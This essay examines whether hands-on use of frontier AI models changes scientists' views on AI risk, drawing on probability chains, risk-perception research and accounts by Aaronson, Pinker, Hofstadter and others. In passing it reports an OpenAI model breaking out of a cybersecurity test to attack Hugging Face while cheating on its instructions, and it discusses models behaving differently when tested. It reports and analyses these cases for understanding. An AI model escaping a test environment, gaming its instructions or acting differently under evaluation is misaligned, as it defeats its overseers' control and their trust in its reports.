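# Do scientists who use frontier AI models change their minds about AI risk?

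## What using a model can and cannot tell a scientist about risk

Scientists began trying general-purpose AI models on their own research soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Since then, many mathematicians, biologists, chemists and physicists have publicly described what the models did for them and how the experience changed their views. Some were unimpressed, some were delighted, and others became worried about their own field or about the survival of humanity. Their accounts attract attention partly because most of these scientists neither build nor sell AI, so their warnings are harder to dismiss as advertising than those of someone who runs an AI company.

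In September 2026, 42 mathematicians who are Fellows of the Royal Society, the UK's national academy of sciences, wrote to its president, Paul Nurse. In the *Open Letter to Paul Nurse*, they express "extreme concern" about the pace of AI development and its implications for humanity, and they state that none of them has any significant involvement with AI companies. The Oxford mathematician Ben Green introduced the letter in *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk* (2026). He responds there to the suspicion that such talk is industry hype, writing that mathematicians, perhaps more than other scientists, "can see independently, and very clearly" that the speed of development is a reason to be very worried.

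Mathematicians can see first-hand that models do mathematics. Several more things would have to be true for models to endanger humanity, and a scientist's own use of a model is good evidence for some of them and poor evidence for others.

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given date, so a frontier model from early 2023 would no longer qualify. *Hands-on exposure* is a scientist's own use of a model on problems from their field, which excludes reading about a result or watching a company's demonstration. An *outside scientist* is a researcher whose training and career lie outside machine learning, though several of the most quoted ones have ties to AI companies.

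A *capability judgment* is a belief about what AI can do now or will be able to do by some date. A *risk judgment* is a belief about how likely and how bad the harms from AI are. Risk judgments are hard to infer from what people say. Someone who says "I'm not worried" may think the probability of harm is negligible, or may think it is not negligible but should be ignored. In *The Basic Argument for AI Safety*, the philosopher Richard Chappell (2026) complains that when other philosophers confidently dismiss AI risk, he usually cannot tell which of these they mean. Two scientists might both put the chance of catastrophe at 3%, but only one might be worried enough to sign an open letter.

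### Four things people call "AI risk"

People use the phrase "AI risk" for at least four worries, and the terms they use for these worries overlap. *Is AI an existential threat to mathematics?* (Luckhurst, 2026) uses "existential threat" to mean a threat to mathematics as a discipline, but the feature's summary also mentions AI developers' fear of human extinction. In the same autumn, *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion of their discipline* (Howlett, 2026) reported that 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, had complained of a "severe misalignment" between the tech industry and their field. AI safety researchers use "misalignment" to mean that an AI system has goals its developers or users do not want. A hurried reader could mistake both headlines for predictions of catastrophe.

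*Errors in research* are the most familiar of the four. A model can give a flawed proof, cite a paper that doesn't exist or write code with a bug, which harms the research and anyone who relies on it. Scientists who use models see these errors firsthand and have the training to catch many of them. Worry about these errors normally shrinks as models improve.

*Discipline risk* is harm to a field itself, such as lost jobs, lost understanding, lost credit or a literature filled with unreliable papers. It normally grows as models improve. The medallists' declaration, which Terence Tao (2026) announced on September 11 as one of its signatories, concerns this kind of risk. Timothy Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, quotes what he takes to be its principal argument, that solving problems is only a tool and a proxy for understanding, and that mass production of true-or-false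 answers could ruin the ground from which new ideas grow. In this argument, the harm comes from models doing exactly what companies ask of them, which is to solve problems quickly.

*Misuse risk* is the risk that people will use AI as a tool to do harm, for example to make a weapon. A model's obedience to its users contributes to this risk. The size of the risk depends on what people can learn from the model, how well its safeguards work, and what a would-be attacker still lacks, such as materials or laboratory skill. A biologist who tries a model on laboratory problems may learn something about these factors, but a mathematician who tries it on lemmas will learn almost nothing about them.

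*Loss-of-control risk* is the risk of harm from AI systems that act against human intentions and cannot be stopped, with human extinction as the extreme case. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) reports that neither the AI literature nor other safety-critical industries offer a clear common definition. Even so, California's Senate Bill 53 counts loss of control among the critical safety incidents that frontier developers should identify and report, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats it as a systemic risk.

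These worries rest on different facts, so a single observation can raise one and lower another. Suppose that models became flawless research assistants that carried out every instruction. Errors in research would almost disappear. Discipline risk would get worse, since every department would have to work out what its junior researchers were for. Misuse risk would probably get worse too, because the models would be as useful for making poisons as for making medicines unless something made them refuse. The models' obedience would reassure people who feared loss of control, for as long as it lasted.

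Real people hold mixed views of this kind. In the post on the medallists' letter, Gowers agrees that mathematics faces a crisis. A month later, in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) wrote that climate change had until recently been his "anxiety of choice" and that he had thought much less about extinction by AI. The economics writer Noah Smith describes a different mix in *Updated thoughts on AI risk*. He had not foreseen that language models would write code from start to finish, and this ability opened up many frightening scenarios he had not considered in early 2023. But he had become less scared of a robot uprising, at least for the moment.

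### The chain from capability to catastrophe

Loss-of-control risk is the hardest of the four to connect with anything a scientist sees while using a model. It helps to split the path to an existential catastrophe from AI into several enabling steps, as Joe Carlsmith did in 2021 when he was an analyst at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. *Power seeking AI and existential risk*, a summary of his work, explains that he assigned a probability to each step and multiplied them, which gave a roughly 5% chance of catastrophe by 2070. A year later he raised the figure to more than 10%.

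For judging what scientists learn from use, three steps are enough:

P(catastrophe) = P(C) × P(M given C) × P(F given C and M)

C is the event that AI surpasses experts across research by some chosen date. M is the event that this AI pursues goals people do not want. F is the event that people fail to stop it. P(M given C) is the probability that AI pursues such goals if it has already surpassed experts across research, so it concerns systems that capable, rather than the models scientists use today.

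The equation is exact only if "catastrophe" means that all three things happen. Other routes to disaster, such as deliberate misuse or giving a weaker system control of something vital, would add to the risk.

Critics have also objected that a long chain of steps can yield a small number simply because it is long, a problem known as the multiple-stage fallacy. In the discussion of his *Draft report on existential risk from power seeking AI*, Carlsmith grants that this is a real worry, but answers that refusing to split a claim can hide how many separate things must be true for it to hold. He added an appendix that restates the argument with fewer premises. *Eli's review of Is power seeking AI an existential risk* also objects that Carlsmith lists the steps to catastrophe, when he could equally have listed what has to go right for the world to become safe, and that this choice may bias everyone's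 estimates downward. These are good reasons to distrust the final probability, but they matter less here, where the chain is used to show which factor's estimate a given experience can change.

A hypothetical mathematician has read about AI but never used it for research. She puts P(C) at 0.2, P(M given C) at 0.2 and P(F given C and M) at 0.25, so her probability of catastrophe is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.25, or 1%.

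Then she gives a frontier model a lemma that has been holding up her current paper, and the model proves it. She thinks such a success is four times as likely if C is true as if C is false. Using Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability on new evidence, she multiplies her odds on C by four. Her odds were 1 to 4 (0.2 against 0.8), so they become 4 to 4, a probability of 0.5. The total rises to 2.5%.

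Her estimate of the risk has more than doubled in an afternoon, only because her judgment about capability changed. If she became certain of C, the total would be 1 × 0.2 × 0.25, or 5%. No theorem that a model proves can take her past that as long as she leaves the other two numbers alone.

Suppose she keeps using the model every day for several months. It does what she asks, admits mistakes when she points them out and shows no sign of wanting anything. She concludes that models are obedient and lowers P(M given C) to 0.08. The total is now 0.5 × 0.08 × 0.25, which is 1% again.

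| Stage | P(C) | P(M given C) | P(F given C and M) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before she uses a model | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 1% |
| After the model proves her lemma | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 2.5% |
| If she became certain of C | 1 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 5% |
| After the lemma and months of obedient service | 0.5 | 0.08 | 0.25 | 1% |

Using the model changed two of the scientist's beliefs a lot, in opposite directions. But a pollster who asked her before and after whether AI endangers humanity would record no change, and might wrongly infer that using models doesn't affect scientists' fears.

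### How much daily obedience proves

Her update on C looks reasonable. She knows her field and how hard the lemma was, and she can check the proof line by line. The factor of four is debatable, since one lemma in one area of mathematics is weak evidence about chemistry or field biology, but her training equips her to answer this sort of question.

Her update on M is much harder to justify. To get from 0.2 to 0.08 by Bayes' rule, she has to believe that months of good behaviour are almost three times as likely if M is false as if M is true. But a system with unwanted goals might help with her bibliography just as well as one without them. Suppose instead that she expects good behaviour for certain if M is false and with 90% probability if M is true. Then P(M given C) falls only to about 0.18, and her total stays near 2.3%.

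There are reasons to think the smaller update is closer to right. Ordinary research tasks, such as formatting a manuscript, give a model little opportunity to misbehave in the ways that matter. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, notes that many of the risks its evaluators test for arise only in high-stakes tasks, in which models are probably not yet deployed. Good behavior in one setting also may not carry over to another, which is a problem even for professional testers. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a benchmark that measures models' ability to detect tests, explains that a model with this ability may behave differently in a test than in real use. Failures may also be too rare for any one user to encounter. Finally, M concerns AI that surpasses experts across research, which may be a later system trained differently.

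Daily use does give some evidence about M. A mathematician who catches a model disguising a gap in a proof has minor but relevant evidence, and a record of good behaviour that held up as models grew much stronger ought to reassure people somewhat. But familiarity has not settled the matter even among people who know the technology far better than any outside scientist. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found that their opinions fell into two clusters. Experts in one saw AI as a controllable tool, and those in the other saw it as an uncontrollable agent. The survey defined artificial general intelligence as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists, which is close to C, so the two groups seem to disagree more about M and F than about what AI will be able to do. The least concerned experts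 were also the least familiar with concepts from AI safety. Learning the concepts may produce concern, or people who are already concerned may just be more likely to learn them.

Even a major public failure can leave M unresolved. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that observers called it the first real-world case of a loss-of-control scenario. But Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, said that the agent had not gone rogue and that it did what its instructions asked, cheating along the way (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*). Whether cheating on that scale counts as pursuing "ends people do not want" is a central question in the disagreement about M,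 and a chemist who uses a chatbot is no better able to answer it than anyone else who reads the news.

A scientist learns almost nothing from using a model about whether people could stop an AI system that was running on thousands of machines, with access to money and computer networks. The scientist can always close the window, but stopping such a system would depend on monitoring, the permissions its operators had given it, and how fast companies and governments reacted. Users can't see any of these when they use a model.

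Using a model mainly gives a scientist evidence about C, may mislead them about M, and can give them reasons to be both more and less afraid. Its effect depends on what they already believed, so familiarity won't alarm everyone or make everyone complacent. A scientist who starts out sceptical of C has a lot of room to become alarmed, while one who has always taken C for granted has none and may well be mostly reassured.

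### Three questions for every account

Scientists who write about their conversion, or their lack of one, rarely separate these things for the reader. Three questions help.

How much a scientist's experience with a model shows depends on which model it was and when they used it. An invented reference in 2023 is evidence about a 2023 model. No reasoning model (a language model trained to work through a problem at length before it answers) was public before late 2024, so earlier trials cannot have involved one. It also matters who picked the problem, how long the trial lasted and on what terms the scientist had access. Gowers says that he has contacts in OpenAI's mathematics group, has had early access to some of its models (typically by a few days) and gets its Pro models free, but that the company has never paid him. Tao supports the Royal Society letter but, as he explains in a note above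 Green's post, was not eligible to sign it because he has collaborated with the AI industry in various ways.

Scientists who say "I have completely changed my mind about AI" usually mean its capabilities, but readers often think they mean its risks. When scientists have changed their minds about risk, one still has to ask which of the four risks they mean. Tao publicly backed two statements within five days in September 2026, the medallists' declaration about mathematics and the Royal Society letter about humanity. Someone who tallied "alarmed mathematicians" would count him twice, for two beliefs he could easily have held one without the other. Green's remark that mathematicians can see the danger for themselves needs the same care, because what they see most directly is C.

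Scientists who use models also read newspapers and talk to colleagues, which may affect their views on AI risk. Those who try a model early may also differ from those who wait. A week before the Royal Society letter, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) described an online panic among people who had just learned that leading AI researchers put the odds of catastrophe at 10%, 20% or sometimes far more. A mathematician who grew frightened that month might have been reacting to a proof, to the panic or to both.

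Gowers is unusually precise about what made him think again about AI risk. Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields medallist who had left mathematical research for AI safety, asked him to join the scientific advisory panel of a new institute, and Gowers accepted because he did not know how worried he ought to be. He read up on the Hugging Face incident. At a conference dinner, the mathematician next to him gave him a copy of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, and he finished it within a day. In January 2025 his main argument against the danger, an argument about M, had been that AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill everyone. The invitation, the news and the book led him to revisit that argument.

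## Before 2022: what familiarity did to fears of earlier technologies

Psychologists had studied how people come to fear or accept new technologies for more than forty years before ChatGPT appeared. They mostly studied members of the public and their attitudes to technologies such as nuclear power and pesticides. Their results still suggest ways that people's attitudes might change as they get used to AI, but some of these predictions conflict.

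### Dread and the unknown

In 1978, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein and two colleagues published a study in which members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon and their husbands judged 30 activities and technologies, from bicycles to nuclear power. Fox-Glassman and Weber repeated the study with 75 Americans in 2013 and described its method in *What makes risk acceptable?* (2016). Participants who judged risk gave the least risky item a score of 10 and scored the others in proportion, so a score of 20 meant twice as risky as that item.

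All participants then rated every item from 1 to 7 on nine scales. They rated how new the risk was, how well science and the people exposed to it understood it, and how soon the harm would follow. They also rated whether people took the risk voluntarily, whether skill could protect them, whether it killed people one at a time or in large numbers, and how likely a mishap was to be fatal. Another scale ran from risks people had learned to live with and could think about calmly to risks they dreaded "on the level of a gut reaction".

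Many of these ratings rose and fell together, and researchers used factor analysis to reduce them to two underlying dimensions. By 1987, when Slovic reviewed the field in *Perception of risk*, researchers described the first, *dread risk*, as high when a hazard feels uncontrollable, catastrophic and fatal, and when some people bear the risks while others get the benefits. The second, *unknown risk*, is high when a hazard is new, its effects are delayed or hard to observe, and neither scientists nor the people exposed understand it well.

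Dread affected how risky something seemed more than familiarity did. *Rating the Risks* reports that ratings of dread and lethality, together with people's own estimates of deaths in normal and disastrous years, predicted lay people's risk scores almost perfectly. Experts' scores followed annual deaths and were unrelated to any of the nine risk characteristics studied. The two groups disagreed sharply about nuclear power, largely because lay people were thinking about its worst year. Almost 40% of them expected more than 10,000 deaths if the next year were disastrous. The argument about loss-of-control risk from AI is also about a worst year, so counting last year's deaths can't settle it.

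Familiarity should lower unknown risk almost automatically, since people who have lived with a technology for years no longer find it new and usually know more about it. It has less effect on dread, because a technology that could kill a great many people at once can still do so after people get used to it. Familiarity and dread aren't fully separate, though, because the dread scale measures whether people have "learned to live with" a risk, which is one way of describing familiarity.

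The repeat study offers a rough test. These are the average ratings across all 30 items on the scales most relevant to the two dimensions:

| Scale | What a 7 means | 1978 | 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newness | Old and familiar | 4.41 | 5.33 |
| Known to people exposed | Not known | 3.78 | 2.99 |
| Known to science | Not known | 2.98 | 2.40 |
| Dread | Great dread | 2.85 | 2.84 |
| Severity | Certain to be fatal | 4.37 | 4.16 |
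| Catastrophic potential | Kills many at once | 2.50 | 3.19 |
| Control | Controllable | 3.73 | 4.32 |

People came to see the risks as older and better understood, but average dread did not change. They felt more able to control the risks but also thought them more likely to kill many people at once. In 1978, nuclear power had been an outlier on both dread and unknown risk. By 2013, it ranked only tenth of the 30 on unknown risk but still had the highest dread rating.

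This is weak evidence about how familiarity changes any one person's fears. The two samples were small and made up of different people, and Fox-Glassman and Weber treat the shifts as rough qualitative estimates. The technologies themselves had also changed. Flying became safer and fell on the dread dimension. Vaccination also became safer but rose on both dimensions, which Fox-Glassman and Weber connect with people loudly questioning it in public.

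Even when familiarity makes a risk feel known, it may not make the risk feel smaller. In the 2013 data, among technologies that people dreaded equally, participants rated those with better-known risks as riskier. Handguns and smoking are familiar, and both ranked near the top. A scientist who talks to a model every day may likewise stop finding it strange and still think its successors could be deadly.

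### What people miss when they learn by experience

Psychometric studies measure what people think of a hazard, regardless of how they formed that opinion. Another line of research compares *decisions from description*, in which people read the possible outcomes and their probabilities, with *decisions from experience*, in which they learn by trying and know only what has happened to them so far.

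*Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004) compared choices based on written odds with choices based on experience, in 100 students at the Technion in Haifa. Each student faced three of six pairs of gambles. Half the students read the outcomes and odds on a screen. The other half saw two unlabelled buttons, and each click drew one outcome from the gamble behind that button. They could click as often as they liked before choosing which gamble to play for real money.

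In one problem, students chose between a certain loss of 3 points and a 10% chance of losing 32. The gamble is slightly worse, with an average loss of 3.2 points. Among students who read the odds, 36% took the gamble, compared with 72% of those who clicked the buttons. Across the six problems, the two groups' choices differed by an average of 36 percentage points, always in the direction expected if people who learn from experience give rare events too little weight. People who read the odds tend to give rare events too much weight.

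The main cause was small samples. Students typically clicked only 15 times, or about seven times per button, and 78% of them saw the rare event less often than its true probability would suggest. In the problem with the 32-point loss, all 12 students who had seen the loss less often than expected took the gamble, compared with 6 of the other 13. Recent draws also counted for more than early ones. The second half of a student's draws predicted 75% of final choices and the first half 59%, so a rare event could lose its influence even after a student had seen it.

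Researchers disagree about how much of this is psychology. In *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, Barron and Ursino (2013) recount Fox and Hadar's objection that small samples alone could explain the gap, but argue that it goes beyond sampling error. If Fox and Hadar are right, a scientist who has never seen an AI model do something dangerous only lacks information, which a good published failure rate would supply. If Barron and Ursino are right, the scientist may still act as if the rate were lower, even after learning it.

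Small samples are enough to mislead a heavy user of AI. Suppose that a model fails seriously once in every 10,000 sessions, at random, and that a scientist would recognise the failure if it happened. The chance that she sees none in 500 sessions is

(1 − 1/10,000)^500 ≈ 0.951

or about 95%. At 500 sessions a year, she would have to keep going for almost 14 years to have an even chance of seeing one. Meanwhile, a million users with the same habits would produce about 50,000 such failures a year between them.

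She also learns very little from her clean record. If she began by thinking it was 50% likely that the model had this flaw, 500 sessions without a failure should lower her estimate only to about 49%. If the model instead failed once in every 100 sessions, the chance of her seeing no failure in 500 would be under 1%. Using a model is therefore a good way to discover common faults, such as invented references and broken code, but it reveals little about rare disasters. No amount of personal use could include an outcome such as human extinction, because nobody would survive to learn from it.

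Doctors face a similar problem. Parents who look up the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis read that about one child in 14,000 has seizures afterwards. A doctor can read the same number but has also vaccinated many children and probably never seen it happen. Hertwig and colleagues suggest that this difference could lead parents and doctors to disagree about vaccination. The doctor can check that experience against a reliable number, but a scientist who uses AI has no accepted figure for the chance that a future system will escape control.

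Rare successes are just as easy to miss. In another problem, one option gave a 10% chance of winning 32 points, and 18 of the 25 students who learned by clicking never saw the win. Only 20% of that group chose the option, compared with 48% of the students who read the odds. Similarly, a mathematician who gets bad answers from a model on three hard problems may underrate it if it would have solved one in ten. Someone who happens to see a success first will come away with a very different impression.

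The students were choosing between small sums, which is very different from forming a belief about the future of humanity. But the experiment suggests one reason why a scientist who only reads about AI catastrophe might be more frightened than a colleague who uses a model all day, even if both know the same amount about the danger.

### The familiarity hypothesis and nanotechnology

In the 2000s, polls showed that few Americans had heard much about nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of atoms and molecules, but that those who had were much more likely to think its benefits exceeded its risks. Many people who wrote about nanotechnology therefore expected support to grow as awareness spread, an idea known as the *familiarity hypothesis*.

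Dan Kahan of Yale Law School and four colleagues, including Slovic, tested this in an experiment published in *Nature Nanotechnology*, *Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology* (2009). *The Future of Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions* (Kahan, Braman and colleagues, 2008), a fuller working paper, describes the design. In December 2006, 1,862 American adults took an online survey. About 1,500 of them read only a short, neutral definition of nanotechnology. The other 350 or so also read a paragraph on its possible benefits, such as better treatments for disease, and one on its possible risks, such as harm from breathing in nanomaterials. Everyone then said whether the risks or the benefits were greater.

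The poll result held up among people who had read only the definition. Of those who already knew something about nanotechnology, 81% thought its benefits outweighed its risks, against 47% of the rest. But the people who knew about it were also less worried about mad cow disease, nuclear power, private gun ownership and the internet. Learning about nanotechnology can't plausibly have reduced their fear of mad cow disease, so something else about them must have made them both less worried in general and more likely to have read about nanotechnology.

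Their values were part of the explanation. People with individualistic values, who tend to dislike restrictions on markets and private choices, were more likely to know about nanotechnology, as were men and people with more education. This is a *selection effect*, meaning that people who knew about nanotechnology already differed from those who didn't before they learned about it. In the Pew Charitable Trusts' *Nanotechnology* (2008), a press release on the experiment, Kahan said that people who are enthusiastic about technology and believe it can be safe tend to hear about new technologies first.

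The two extra paragraphs did not make people more favourable on average. On a four-point scale, where higher numbers meant greater benefits relative to risks, the mean was 2.66 without them and 2.65 with them. But the information had opposite effects on two groups. People who combined individualistic values with respect for hierarchy scored 2.65 without it and 2.81 with it. People who combined egalitarian and communitarian values, and who tend to blame industry for inequality, scored 2.73 without it and 2.57 with it. Kahan and colleagues concluded that people had interpreted the same balanced information to fit their values.

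The shifts were small, but participants read only two paragraphs, which is very different from using a tool for months. A mathematician who has checked a model's proof can't dismiss it as easily as a reader can dismiss a sentence about benefits as propaganda. The experiment is therefore a better guide to judgments about risk, where the evidence is indirect and values have more influence, than to judgments about capability.

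In another experiment, described in *Toward a Comprehensive Strategy for Nanotechnology Risk Communication* (Kahan and Rejeski, 2009), Kahan's group had people read arguments from fictional experts with recognisable values. Readers tended to side with the expert who seemed to share their own values, whichever position that expert took. When such experts appeared on both sides, readers' views converged. A mathematician's warning might therefore move other mathematicians more than the same warning from an AI company, even if none of them had used a model recently.

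### Four predictions about scientists and AI

Together with the probability chain from the previous section, this research supports four rival predictions about what happens when scientists use frontier models.

The decisions-from-experience work suggests *dismissal through habit*, in which hundreds of uneventful sessions make the danger feel remote. If this is happening, scientists should worry less the longer they use models, even as their opinion of the models' abilities holds steady or rises. They should also cite their own trouble-free use as a reason. A widely reported failure might alarm them, but the alarm should fade after more uneventful sessions.

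In *dismissal through seeing errors*, a scientist worries less about AI after judging it to be less capable. For example, a chemist who sees a model make an elementary mistake decides that talk of superhuman AI is silly. Accounts of this kind should name particular mistakes, and they should be most common when models make many of them. The chemist should also become more worried when a later model stops making those mistakes. If the chemist instead finds a new reason for calm with each release, the mistakes were probably never the real reason.

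The older research offers least support for *alarm through surprise at competence*, since it mostly studied hazards whose capabilities were not in doubt. The closest parallel is the student who draws the rare win. If surprise at competence causes alarm, a scientist's change of mind should be traceable to a date, a named model and a problem the scientist had thought was beyond it. People who had expected little of AI should change their minds most, and their view of what it can do should change before their view of its danger. If their estimate of the risk of catastrophe rises more than capability alone can explain, that would suggest another cause, such as a book or a colleague.

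The nanotechnology experiment suggests that familiarity with AI would have no effect on scientists' fears, because their prior attitudes would decide what they conclude. Scientists who had always distrusted the technology industry would draw the opposite conclusion about risk from the same evidence as enthusiasts. Surveys might still find that users are calmer than non-users, but that difference would have existed before they used the models. Trials that give people access at random should then find that fears change little on average, or that the views of people with different values diverge.

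A survey at a single date can't separate these predictions very well. If frequent users are less worried than other scientists, habit, errors and prior attitudes can each explain it. To tell them apart, researchers need to ask the same people before and after they use a model. They also need to ask about capability and risk separately, because alarm and reassurance can cancel out in a single answer.

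Public accounts are also biased towards changes of mind, because a scientist who tried a model and kept the same opinion about AI risk has much less reason to write about it than one whose opinion changed. The accounts will therefore make such changes look more common than they are, and make it hard to tell how often using a model had no effect.

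## 2022 to 2024: first encounters with ChatGPT, GPT-4 and o1

Scott Aaronson, Steven Pinker, Douglas Hofstadter and Terence Tao all published early opinions of large language models. Newer models have long since replaced the ones they judged, so their opinions are of little use for judging what a scientist can use in December 2026. But all four wrote or spoke at the time, before anyone knew how good the next model would be, so their accounts are less prone to hindsight than those of scientists who describe years later how they changed their minds.

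### Scott Aaronson goes to OpenAI

Aaronson, who studies quantum computing and computational complexity at the University of Texas at Austin, took up AI safety five months before ChatGPT came out. In a June 2022 blog post, *OpenAI!*, he announced that he would spend a year on leave at OpenAI, working on the theory of how to get an AI to do what people want. He stayed longer than planned, and in January 2024 he told The Texas Orator (2024) that he was on leave for "a couple of years".

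He had known the arguments about AI risk since about 2005 but had kept his distance from them. He used to ask what he was supposed to do about it now, even if a superintelligent AI might one day kill everyone. In *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism* (2022), he explained that a science needs either experiments or a rigorous mathematical theory so that researchers can tell when they have gone wrong, and that AI safety had seemed to him to have neither.

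Two OpenAI models, the text generator GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E 2, changed his mind. He had not expected anything so impressive by 2022, and he wrote that such systems made worrying about human-level AI seem "more like prudence than like science fiction". Anyone with access to them could also test whether a safety measure worked. Meanwhile, his former student Paul Christiano had begun to lay the foundations of a theory. Readers of his own blog had asked what it would take for him to work on the problem, and Jan Leike of OpenAI happened to see his answer and wrote to ask if he was serious.

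So the same surprise made Aaronson take the danger more seriously and feel more hopeful about averting it. In the probability chain, he raised his estimate of C, that AI will surpass experts across research, and came to think that people could do something about the later steps. But his surprise didn't come from hands-on exposure in the strict sense. He describes enjoying the models with his children and asking DALL-E for two cats playing basketball in outer space. He doesn't describe giving either model a problem in complexity theory, and in the lecture he said GPT still struggled with some high-school and college mathematics. He did think it "extremely plausible" that models would be proving the lemmas in his papers within five years.

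Aaronson gave no probability of disaster in his announcement. He first gave a clear figure in March 2023, in *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, putting the chance that the race to build generative AI would play a central causal role in human extinction at about 2%. He thought it at least as likely that the race would play a central role in saving humanity.

Some readers had already mistakenly credited him with a 2% estimate. He had written earlier that he might accept a risk of existential catastrophe as high as 0.02 in exchange for learning the answers to humanity's greatest questions, but that was a limit on the risk he would tolerate. His later estimate of the actual risk depends heavily on its wording, because even before the rise of AI he had put the chance of an existential catastrophe from any cause in the coming century far above 2%, and he expected AI to be involved somehow in any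 catastrophe that did happen.

Doubt about C can't explain Aaronson's low figure, since in the same post he mocks colleagues who keep announcing what AI will never do. He argues mostly against M, the claim that such an AI would pursue goals people do not want. People who expect catastrophe usually rely on the *orthogonality thesis*, which holds that any level of intelligence can go with any goal, so a mind far beyond Einstein's might care only about making paperclips. Aaronson accepts that this is possible but thinks it would be unusual. He argues that education has tended to improve people's goals as well as their ability to reach them, and that in the Second World War the more moral side also attracted most of the best scientists. He adds that ChatGPT has no single obvious goal, and that future systems may not either.

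The argument from education is weak, and he half admits this when he imagines critics calling his human comparisons irrelevant. Schools teach children who already have some capacity for sympathy, and we don't know whether an AI system would start with anything like it. His remark about ChatGPT is the only part of the case that draws on a real model.

He also gives a more personal explanation, which he calls an emotional answer to an emotional question. Other children bullied him at school for being clever, and he has spent his life opposing people who fear and suppress intelligence. He didn't want to treat an AI the same way merely because it was smarter than he was. This is a good example of what the nanotechnology experiments suggested, that people's values shape their conclusions about a risk when the evidence is indirect. He was working for OpenAI at the time, under a non-disclosure agreement,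 though he thought the company's critics were right to hold it to its promises.

### Three sceptics and the errors they cited

Ten days after announcing his move, Aaronson published a debate with the psychologist Steven Pinker, *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (2022). Pinker was much less impressed by GPT-3 than Aaronson was. He cited "silly blunders" that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis had elicited from the model, and he doubted that larger versions would stop making them. He also noted that OpenAI had trained GPT-3 on half a trillion words, equal to about 10,000 years of continuous speech, while a child learns to talk fairly well in three years. He wrote that nobody was using it to answer email or draft a legal brief except to show that it could produce an imitation.

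Pinker's argument against existential risk did not depend on these failures. He defined intelligence as the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment, so there are as many intelligences as goals and environments. On this view, engineers will build better and better gadgets, but never an all-purpose superintelligence. Aaronson replied that an AI able to say whatever Einstein would have said, while thinking a thousand times faster, would surely count as a superintelligence. Pinker answered that a thousandfold speed-up barely helps when the number of possible theories grows exponentially, and that scientists would still have to wait for their experiments. He expected harm from AI to come from particular systems, such as those that put people out of work or helped to deceive them.

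Pinker admitted that GPT-3 had refuted his intuitions about what such a network could do. He also said in advance that even if later models avoided earlier models' blunders, this would not show they were approaching general intelligence. He is therefore a poor example of someone who dismissed the models because he saw them make errors.

The economist Gary Smith tested GPT-3 himself. *Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3?* (2022) quotes one test, in which he asked whether it was safe to walk downstairs backwards with his eyes closed. GPT-3's answer was that there was nothing to worry about, because spiral stairs curve outwards. Answers like this made it hard to believe the common claim that people could barely tell the model's writing from a human's.

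Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist at Indiana University, was a third critic that year. In The Economist, he and a colleague published absurd questions they had put to GPT-3, such as when Egypt had been transported across the Golden Gate Bridge for the second time. GPT-3 answered them as if they made sense. They concluded that it had no understanding of what it was saying and no awareness of that lack.

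Other people soon tried the same questions. *Contra Hofstadter on GPT-3 Nonsense* reports that GPT-3 identified many of the nonsense questions when someone told it beforehand that some might be nonsense and that it should answer those with "yo be real". But one reader who repeated the test found that it gave the same reply to a sensible question about President Warren Harding's great-grandparents, so it may have been picking out questions it couldn't answer. Another reader reran the first reader's questions with different settings and got better results.

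Another objection was that the warning made the task much easier. Nonsense questions are rare in ordinary text, so a model without a warning might start from a probability of about 1 in 10,000 that a question is nonsense. With the warning, it might start from 1 in 3. To become 80% confident by Bayes' rule, the unwarned model needs evidence that favours nonsense by about 40,000 to 1, while the warned one needs only 8 to 1. An odd pairing of words such as "transport" and "Egypt" might provide that much evidence, even if the model had no real grasp of countries or bridges.

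ChatGPT made most of this argument obsolete within months. Readers of the same post reported that it handled Hofstadter's examples without any warning. Aaronson had described the pattern in his lecture. GPT-3 had confidently answered that a two-legged cheetah would outrun a four-legged zebra, but it often correctly answered common-sense questions that its predecessor had failed, and its successor often corrected GPT-3's own failures. He thought it "extremely risky" to base a case against AI on such examples.

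These repairs are weaker evidence than they look, because a model may have been trained on a famous trick question and the commentary about it. ChatGPT also kept inventing facts on other topics. Still, a scientist who concluded from the Egypt question that language models would never distinguish sense from nonsense would have been wrong within a year.

### Douglas Hofstadter's fear

Hofstadter is best known for *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, his 1979 book about minds, machines and self-reference. In 2018 he criticised Google Translate for processing text quickly without understanding any of it. In June 2023, in an interview titled *Doug Hofstadter*, he told the podcast host Amy Jo Kim that he was terrified, and that humanity might soon be "eclipsed" by something as incomprehensible to us as we are to cockroaches. He said he thought about it every day, and that it depressed him more than anything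 had for a very long time. Asked when it might happen, he said that part of him thought five years, part thought 20, and part had no idea.

Douglas Hofstadter greatly changed his mind about what AI could do. He had always believed that a machine could match a human mind in principle, but he had expected it to take hundreds of years. He was especially surprised that a network in which signals travel in only one direction could produce good answers, because he had thought that deep thinking required loops. In David Brooks's column *'Human Beings Are Soon Going to Be Eclipsed'* (2023), Hofstadter adds that two years earlier AI could not reliably find the essence of a situation, which he had long considered the core of intelligence, but that it was now doing so all the time.

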